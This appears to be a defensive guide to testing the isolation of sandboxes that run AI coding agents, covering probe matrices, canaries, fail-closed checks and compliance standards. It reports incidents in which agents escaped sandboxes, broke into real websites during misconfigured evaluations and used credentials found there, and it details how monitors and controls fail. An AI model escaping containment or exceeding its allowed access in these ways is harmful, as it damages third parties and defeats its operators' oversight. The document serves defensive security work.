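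A larger token budget can have a similar effect. In the original runs, which stopped at 2.5 million tokens, success rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the budget. The later runs allowed 100 million. Marchand and colleagues warn that finding no successes at one budget does not rule out a vulnerability, because the smooth trend averages over many weaknesses and a particular one may take a minimum amount of work to exploit. A tester should therefore report the token budget alongside the bound and include a few very long runs.

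Clean runs, however many, are evidence only about the paths that the tester could try. If the test copy has no query tool, 3,000 clean runs provide no evidence about the query tool. Similarly, runs that start after the setup phase provide no evidence about attacks during setup, and runs in a sandbox that no earlier task has used provide none about access to what earlier tasks leave behind.

Repeating a probe adds nothing when the access rule is fixed. If the agent process's account has no permission to open the folder of Postgres backups, the kernel will refuse every attempt for the same reason. One probe with a working control is enough to test that path, and the remaining effort should go to other paths, accounts and moments. A suite that runs 90 of the 96 cells a hundred times each still leaves six untested. Repetition is useful where chance affects the result, such as when a model chooses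 what to try or when a fault appears only if two tasks use a pooled connection at the same time.

This difference also limits what we can predict from "ten successes in 1,000 runs". How soon a model finds a fault depends on chance, but after that the same path may work every time. An attacker who needs 100 attempts to get into the database may need only one to get back in the next day. The expected number of successes is therefore a poor estimate of how many customers would lose data.

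### Whether sandboxing is enough

The events of 2026 led security specialists to argue over whether any sandbox can hold a capable agent. In September, the cryptographer Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins University weighed the arguments, mostly other people's, in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026). His account of the OpenAI incident contains evidence for both sides. The agents first got out through previously unknown flaws in the package service, which ordinary maintenance would not have fixed. But OpenAI then rebuilt the service without repairing a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks.

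After testing GPT-5.6-Cyber, Trail of Bits concluded that nobody can assume an ordinary virtual machine will contain a sufficiently advanced agent. The company advises treating such an agent as an "advanced persistent threat", a term for skilled attackers who keep working on one target. The security writer Bruce Schneier quotes this conclusion in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) and adds, "It won't work." Axios reports in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that researchers who studied the July incident think better security controls alone will not prevent similar events as agents become more capable.

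By contrast, the chief executive of Coder argues in TechRadar that the escape is a "red herring" because OpenAI's sandbox was badly built, and that a properly configured one would have changed the outcome. Jason Keirstead of the software company LangGuard AI was more specific, telling The Stack that the agents didn't need access to a caching proxy because people or other agents outside the sandbox could have placed the packages in a read-only location. He also asked why OpenAI hadn't made outgoing connections impossible, and said that high-security tests normally use a data diode, which lets data travel in only one direction.

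Coder and LangGuard AI both sell software in this field, so their spokesmen have a commercial interest in the idea that better products would solve the problem. But James Mickens, a Harvard computer scientist with no such product to sell, also wants stronger sandboxes. In the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), he says his group has published work on new software and hardware to make escapes harder, though he does not claim that this would be enough.

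The best reply to Trail of Bits is that it tested an off-the-shelf virtual machine, and its own explanation suggests a fix. It blames the amount of software that an agent can attack, including ordinary features such as a display. An operator can reduce that amount by removing the display, most of the virtual devices and the network connection. Keirstead's read-only packages, which amount to the static package set described earlier, follow the same principle.

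The best answer to Coder's argument is that nobody can be certain beforehand that a sandbox is "properly configured". OpenAI had hardened its virtual machines by October, and its agents still found previously unknown flaws in them. A hardened sandbox also has to let work out. The example service must accept a customer's code and return a fix, so it can't put a one-way device in front of everything.

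The two positions overlap. Marchand and colleagues cite NCSC guidance that treats a hypervisor, the software that separates virtual machines, as the bare minimum, with a container inside it to remove further rights. This is compatible with Trail of Bits' warning, because a minimum may not be enough. OpenAI's practice draws on both positions. The company removed internet access from frontier training, as Keirstead would want, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists sandboxing as one protection alongside model alignment, blocking safeguards and monitoring.

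Anthropic divides the risk of an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Training a model to respect limits makes an attempt less likely, while a sandbox limits the damage if one occurs. In the example service, there is a strong case for removing any connection the agent process can work without, such as the one to Postgres. The objection that sandboxing isn't enough applies most strongly to connections that have to stay, such as the adapter's link to the code host. For those, the operator has to rely on narrow permissions, a delay before any change takes effect, and somebody who looks at what the agent sends.

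## Why a manual walkthrough is not enough, and what replaces it

A team that wants to launch next week may prefer a manual walkthrough because it is quicker than testing 96 cells and their control runs. In a walkthrough, a person steps through a configuration or types a few commands to confirm that the isolation looks right. This is a good way to begin, but it gives too little evidence for a decision to release.

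### What a walkthrough finds

An automated suite can't test a resource that nobody has listed, and people find forgotten resources by looking around. *Your AI Coding Agent Can't Steal What It Never Had* (Khan, 2026) describes a two-week test of Docker Sandboxes on a laptop that Khan uses to manage eight Kubernetes clusters. His inventory of the laptop includes cloud logins, SSH keys, access files for a dozen clusters and more than 20 repositories, some with real API keys in their settings files.

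A person can also notice that a product works differently from its description. Khan found that one mode for running agents in parallel gives each agent its own Git branch but puts them all in one microVM, with a shared Docker daemon and network. A team that assumed parallel agents were isolated from each other could have put two customers' agents in one sandbox. He also found that adding a rule to block an address doesn't remove an earlier rule that allows it.

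Walkthroughs also help settle who owns a setting. GitLab's Duo Agent Platform runs coding agents as automated jobs called flows. The owner of a group of projects sets the network rules, and each project can propose additions. According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, a checkbox in the owner's settings determines whether a project's additions take effect. If the owner and the project team each believe that the other controls the rules, they will probably discover the misunderstanding sooner by talking than by running a probe.

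### Seven commands and 96 cells

After an agent repaired a faulty Kubernetes deployment in the sandbox, Khan presented seven "isolation proofs". The table compares them with the matrix of resources, paths and moments, counting his other repositories as the other workspaces and his API key as the adapter's token.

| Check | Action | Cells it could fill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the home folder and the SSH folder | Other workspaces by file, token by file |
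| 2 | Search the shell's variables for words such as "token" | Token by environment |
| 3 | Print the proxy's address | None |
| 4 | Count the visible processes | Other workspaces by environment |
| 5 | Print details of the Docker daemon | Other workspaces by local socket |
| 6 | Connect to port 6443 on localhost | None |
| 7 | Summarise the agent's access, without a command | None |

The checks fill at most five of the 96 cells, and that includes the fourth check, which hardly qualifies because counting processes doesn't show whether anyone can read their variables. That was reasonable for Khan, who was writing a demonstration for other developers and had no shared database or mirrors to test. But a team that copied his seven commands into a release checklist would leave most of its service untested.

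The fifth check is the most convincing because Khan compared the daemon's identity with that of the host's daemon and found that they differed. The sixth would have passed even if the sandbox had full access to the host. It tried to reach his cluster at "localhost", but the cluster ran on the host and, as he points out, "localhost" inside the sandbox means the sandbox itself. A control run with the host deliberately opened would have exposed the mistake.

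The second check has a similar weakness because it searches for only a few suspicious words. It would miss a variable called DATABASE_URL that held a complete Postgres login, unless the login contained one of those words. Returning every variable to a checker that searches for the canaries avoids having to guess the names.

### The wrong identity

After the agent exited, Khan typed his commands into the shell session it had used. His commands therefore ran in the right sandbox, which is much better than testing from the host. However, any variable or open connection that belonged only to the agent's process was gone.

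Access can also depend on who starts a task and which image it uses. According to GitLab's *security considerations*, its set-up scripts run with the credentials of whoever triggers the flow, so a test could pass when run by someone with few rights but fail when an administrator starts the same flow. GitLab also provides a default image that runs with administrator rights and a hardened one that doesn't, so a result from the hardened image doesn't apply to the default.

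The tester should therefore run the stand-in process once for each type of user and each image in use. If customers can supply their own images, the tester should include one in which the stand-in process has administrator rights.

### Only the expected paths

Typing commands inside a sandbox shows what other commands run there could do, but the agent's own software may also move data. *AI Agent Governance*, by Roy and Narang, describes how a researcher who uses the name Cereblab intercepted the network traffic of the coding agent Grok Build and found that the program was also sending data out in the background while the agent worked. In a test on a 12 GB repository, it had uploaded about 5.1 GiB to cloud storage when Cereblab stopped recording, and it was still uploading.

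The upload included files that the researcher had told the agent not to read. The model could have obeyed that instruction, because a different part of the program packaged the files. A person inspecting the agent's commands would have seen nothing wrong. The problem became visible when fake secrets that Cereblab had planted in the repository appeared in the captured traffic.

A test of the example service should therefore search outgoing traffic from both the harness and the agent process for the canaries. The harness is only assumed to be trustworthy, and searching its traffic tests that assumption with little extra work.

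Khan's most useful results also came from outside his seven checks, when he probed 13 network addresses. The proxy answered a request to a blocked site with an error page, but the command still exited with a success code. A script that checked only that code would have wrongly recorded a leak. He also found that the sandbox could look up the addresses of blocked sites, though he notes that people commonly assume the proxy handles these lookups too.

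Another of his findings shows that apparent leaks need control tests too. Khan reports that the sandbox connected to github.com on port 9999 and concludes that any port on an approved host is reachable. GitHub offers no public service on that port, so a program between the sandbox and GitHub may have accepted the connection. Repeating the test against a server at an approved address that records incoming connections would show whether they arrive.

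GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) observes that people who review a list of approved services usually consider what data could leave through each one. The July escape showed that they should also list what each service can itself connect to.

### One moment in time

Khan writes that the boundary held "throughout the entire debugging session", but he ran his checks after the agent had finished. They could have missed a folder that the harness mounted only briefly during the task.

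His results also come from version 0.31.1 of Docker Sandboxes. The flaw that let the credential broker send keys to unapproved destinations appeared in version 0.43.0. His finding in June that the sandbox's environment held no key was therefore no evidence about where a later version's broker would send keys.

An agent's behaviour can change even when nobody has installed anything. According to Roy and Narang, Grok's whole-repository uploads stopped on 13 July because of a change on the supplier's servers. That change was an improvement, but a harmful one could arrive the same way. Tests run only after an installation would miss it, so some tests must also run on a fixed schedule.

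GitLab's *2026-06-03* (2026) describes a change to the default configuration that stopped flows from starting when the sandbox was on. The change affected new projects and those with default settings, but not customised ones. The failure was safe because the affected flows did not run at all. Even so, a test on one carefully configured project can miss a fault that every new customer would encounter.

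### Reading a policy instead of testing it

As noted earlier, Chen and Lin (2026) tested 1,709 denylists in *One Goal, Many Commands* and found 69.0 to 98.6 per cent of them fragile, which shows that a written rule can fall far short of its author's intention. Rashidi adds that every enforcement mechanism in his survey assumes an honest policy author and none addresses mistakes in writing the policy, so a sandbox can perfectly enforce a mistaken rule.

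A short rule can also allow far more than a reader expects. In GitLab's configuration, one line turns on the recommended domains, which adds more than 100 addresses, including code hosts and general cloud storage. GitLab warns that an agent could send data out through them. Another line gives the flow access to every local socket on the host.

A product summary can suggest more protection than the default rules provide. GitLab describes its sandbox as providing file system isolation, but the default settings block reads only in the user's SSH folder. They restrict writes more tightly. These defaults may be adequate if each job runs in a fresh container that holds one project. On the example service's shared host, an agent could read the database backups and neighbouring workspaces unless something else protected them.

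Even a correct policy may not be the one in force. GitLab reads a project's settings only from its default branch. If a tester tightens the rules on another branch and checks the new file, the next flow will still use the old rules. The tester can find out which version is active by requesting an address that the new rules should block and comparing the result with the same request under the old policy.

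### Protection that silently fails to start

GitLab's sandbox starts only if the image contains the sandbox program, the flow runs on a runner (a machine that executes automated jobs), and the job can create the namespaces that the program needs. If any condition fails, the flow by default runs unprotected, with only a warning in the job's log. GitLab cautions that an unprotected flow can still run fine.

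GitLab chose this default so that work can continue when the sandbox is unavailable, which may suit a team running its own trusted code. But in the example service, one misconfigured machine could expose every customer whose task ran there, while all the tasks appeared to succeed.

Whether a process can create namespaces depends partly on the host. GitLab says its hardened image needs the host to let ordinary users create them. The same image and policy can therefore provide protection on one runner and none on another, and a walkthrough on a single runner would not reveal the difference.

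Version 19.6 added the setting that makes such jobs fail instead. It applies to every project in a group, and projects can't turn it off. But GitLab warns that the setting can't guarantee isolation if a project uses its own image or set-up script. The check looks for the sandbox program by name, and such a project controls which program has that name.

A test flow of the kind GitLab recommends can request an approved address and a forbidden one, try to read a blocked folder and write where it shouldn't, then print the results in the job's log. It runs as a normal flow, so it has the same image and runner as real work, and anyone on the team can repeat it after a change.

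Its results cover only that run, though, and a project that controls the sandbox program may also affect what the flow prints. The tester should compare the log with an outside server's record of which requests arrived. GitLab also advises limiting traffic with a firewall where the jobs run. The tester can check the firewall by switching the sandbox off and repeating the forbidden request.

### Evaluations that were online by mistake

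In July 2026, the testing firm Irregular ran cyber evaluations that it believed were offline. OpenAI (2026) reports that the firm told the models they had no internet access and asked them to find hidden information in a simulated environment. A misconfiguration had left the environment connected to the internet.

The name of one fictional target happened to match a real domain. A model mistook the real website for part of the simulation, broke into it, and then found and used credentials to operate it. It didn't need an advanced escape technique, because the connection was already open and the site had a basic weakness. The false statement in the prompt made this worse by giving the model a reason to treat everything it could reach as part of the exercise.

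A single probe to a recording server before the evaluation would have revealed the connection. Irregular could also have given its target a name ending in ".test", which internet standards reserve for testing, so the name could never belong to a real site.

Anthropic had a similar failure. On 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency, the company disclosed that Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. A fault can evidently last for months when people trust a boundary without testing it. Irregular also told OpenAI about related incidents involving other labs in its testing environment, so one provider's mistake can affect several customers.

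The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) incident in the same month had a different cause. AISI had deliberately connected its evaluation to the internet so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. A connectivity probe would only have confirmed that the connection existed. The agents had a list of simulated systems to attack but no explicit rules for using the internet, and AISI thinks the lack of rules may have contributed. Of the 19 events it identified, two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another lab's models. The remedy here is to limit what an agent can do through an intended connection, then test those limits.

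### Which results block a release

For the example service, the following results, agreed in advance, should block a release:

- A canary from any of the four resources reaches a task that has no right to it.
- A cell is inconclusive, or it has neither a result nor a recorded reason for its omission.
- A control run fails, or the suite misses a fault that the tester planted.
- The launcher starts an agent process after some part of its protection has failed to load.
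- The separate test of the set-up interval finds that a customer's code can read a secret.

Some findings don't need to be fixed immediately. For example, two tasks might be able to exchange a fraction of a bit per second through the processor, and closing that channel could require a separate host for each customer. An operator who promises only that customers can't read one another's files could accept the channel as an exception. The person who accepts it should be responsible for the data at risk and not have the launch deadline.

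Every exception needs an end date. Without one, a temporary permission for a migration can last as long as the service. When the date passes, the release process should treat the finding as a failure again, so that someone has to fix the problem or renew the exception.

### Which changes trigger a rerun

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New version of the harness, launcher or sandbox software | All 96 cells and the set-up test |
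| New host, or a changed kernel or security setting | All cells on that host |
| New image or set-up script | All cells for tasks that use it, and the set-up test |
| New network rule or approved service | 32 network and tool-call cells |
| Changed database table, view, function or role | 24 database cells |
| New broker version, destination or type of credential | 24 token cells and the broker tests |
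| A stronger model becomes available | Attacks by model-driven testers |
| No known change | All cells, once a month |

Selecting cells saves little time. If each run takes ten seconds, all 192 probes and control runs take 32 minutes, not counting the time to restart the host. Repeating everything is often faster than debating which cells a change could affect. The shorter selections are useful mainly for quick checks while a developer is still working on the change.

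An emergency repair needs a rerun of the isolation tests as much as a planned release does. If a broken sandbox stops customers' tasks, as happened to some GitLab users in June, somebody may turn it off to restore the service. Turning it off should require a second person's approval, and the sandbox should turn back on automatically after a fixed time. The tests should then run before normal work resumes.

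### A start-up check that fails closed

A release test can't detect a firewall that later fails to load on one machine, so the launcher should run a few probes at the start of every task, from the environment where the agent process will run.

For the example service, four tests are enough to catch the most common failures. The check tries to connect to Postgres, open a canary file in a neighbouring workspace and contact an outside recording server, then requests a harmless package that the mirror should provide. The launcher starts the agent process only if the first three attempts are refused and the mirror returns the correct package. Any other result, including a crash or no answer, stops the task.

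The package request is needed because a check that requires only refusals will pass even when the probe program can't connect to anything. The request doesn't prove that each of the other probes works, so the full tests must still include their controls. The harness should supply the probe program and evaluate the responses itself, since GitLab's limitation shows the risk of letting a project control the program that a check relies on.

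Singh used a simple form of this rule in DreamBench-SWE. If the isolated container is unavailable, the benchmark records an isolation failure instead of running the agent without protection, and excludes the failed attempt from its results.

Failing closed makes the service less reliable. If the recording server is down, a strict check could stop all 20 workspaces even though no customer's data is at risk. A second recording server would help, as would an alert that names the failed probe. Some tasks will still stop unnecessarily, and the operator should warn customers of this in advance.

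### Canary alarms in production

Canaries remain useful after release. The operator can add an invented customer to the production database, with a few tasks, a private package and a repository, all containing canaries. No real task has any reason to read them. If one of these canaries appears in a real customer's results or in outgoing traffic, data has crossed a boundary, possibly by a path that no probe covered.

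A credential canary can raise an alarm outside the service. The operator creates a code host account that has no access to any repository and stores its token next to the real one. Nobody should ever log in with this token, so a login attempt shows that it has leaked, even if the attempt comes weeks later from another country.

The canary strings must be too unusual to occur by accident. The scanner in DreamBench-SWE flagged markers such as "1-based", which also appeared in ordinary task text, so Singh had to inspect the flagged records to confirm that no agent had read the hidden files. Long random strings avoid this problem. Backups and search indexes will still copy the canaries legitimately, so the operator needs a list of programs that are allowed to access them.

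An alarm can't prevent the first leak, but it can shorten the time during which data escapes. AISI's evaluation began on 25 July. Its monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and AISI contained the activity within about an hour. Faster detection could therefore have saved more time than faster containment.

The alarms also need testing. Once a month, a trusted program should send a canary through each monitored route, and somebody should measure how long a person takes to respond. Without these tests, a quiet alarm is as ambiguous as a probe that times out, because the alarm may be broken or there may have been nothing to detect.

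### A dated record of scope and exceptions

The record of a test should make it hard for anyone to claim more than the test showed. A good example is Singh's statement, mentioned earlier, that DreamBench-SWE isolated its agents by file system but not by network. The containers needed a network connection to call a hosted model. The prompt told the agents not to make network calls, but Singh does not treat this instruction as isolation.

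In the first run, agents could read files outside their task folders, and another model-driven component could reach the hidden answers. After an adversarial audit revealed both problems, Singh stopped using those results as positive evidence. Three archived tests now check that the containers can't see the benchmark's files or a planted canary. As a control, they also check that the agent and the other component still work.

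Singh also records the exact folders and network settings for the run and warns that adding a folder for debugging could bring the risk back. The three tests are few and cover only one route, but a reader can tell exactly which claims they support.

A record for the example service could be equally short:

> On 8 December 2026, with launcher 4.2 and image 118, a stand-in process for customer A could not read customer B's data or the adapter's token by any tested path. The test covered 92 cells at four moments, and a separate test covered workspace set-up. Four cells did not apply because the mirrors have no control socket. The test did not cover covert channels. There is one exception to the isolation: tasks can see the names of packages that other tasks requested. The head of operations accepted this until 31 January 2027.

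The short record is more useful than a statement that "the sandbox is secure" because, if somebody later adds a control socket to the mirror, the team can see from the record that four omitted cells now need tests.

### What PCI DSS, NIST and OWASP require

The payment-card industry has required tests of internal boundaries for years. Its security standard, PCI DSS, covers fewer of a company's systems if the company separates those that handle card data from the rest of its network. Version 4 requires the company to test that separation by trying to get through it, at least once a year and after any change to the controls. Service providers must test it every six months. The tester may be an employee but must be organisationally independent.

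Two of these rules suit an agent service well: testing after every change, and having someone other than the builders do it. But the required intervals between tests are too long for software that changes every few weeks. Tests of network separation also tend to focus on whether one system can connect to another. In the Supabase demonstration, the agent was allowed to connect to the database, and the harm came from the rights that connection gave it.

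Special Publication 800-53, the general catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), comes closer to the start-up check. Its control SI-6 requires an organisation to verify, at times it specifies, that chosen security functions work. If verification fails, the organisation must alert someone and then shut down the system, restart it or take another action chosen in advance. The catalogue also covers verifying controls after a change. It was not designed for AI agents, but in August 2025 NIST proposed adaptations for AI systems, including separate versions for single agents and groups of agents.

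Rashidi notes that the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) includes "excessive agency" in its list of common risks for language-model applications. The term means giving a system more freedom or access than its task needs. In December 2025, OWASP published a separate list for agents, which includes tool misuse and unexpected code execution. These lists can help a tester think of resources and paths, but they don't define what counts as a pass for a particular service, so the operator still has to.

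### What automated suites miss

An automated suite has the same blind spot as a walkthrough, because people can write probes only for paths they have imagined. The suite is worse in one respect, because a person who sees something odd can investigate it, while a script will miss it in every run. A long series of passes can also make a team more confident without giving it any new evidence.

The problem is worse when one person writes both the policy and its tests. If that person forgot that the harness makes nightly database backups, the policy won't protect the backups and the tests won't cover them. Someone else should therefore list the resources. Model-driven testers can search for more paths, and canaries can reveal a leak whose path is still unknown, if the data passes through a place the checker searches.

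Khan's fourth check shows how a walkthrough can contribute to a suite. The sandbox's processes included a program that forwards requests to the SSH agent, the helper that logs in with a user's keys. None of the seven commands tested what those requests could do. A person who noticed the program in the process list could find out which machines accept the keys and write a probe for each one. The suite could then repeat those probes with every release, including releases that nobody has time to inspect by hand.
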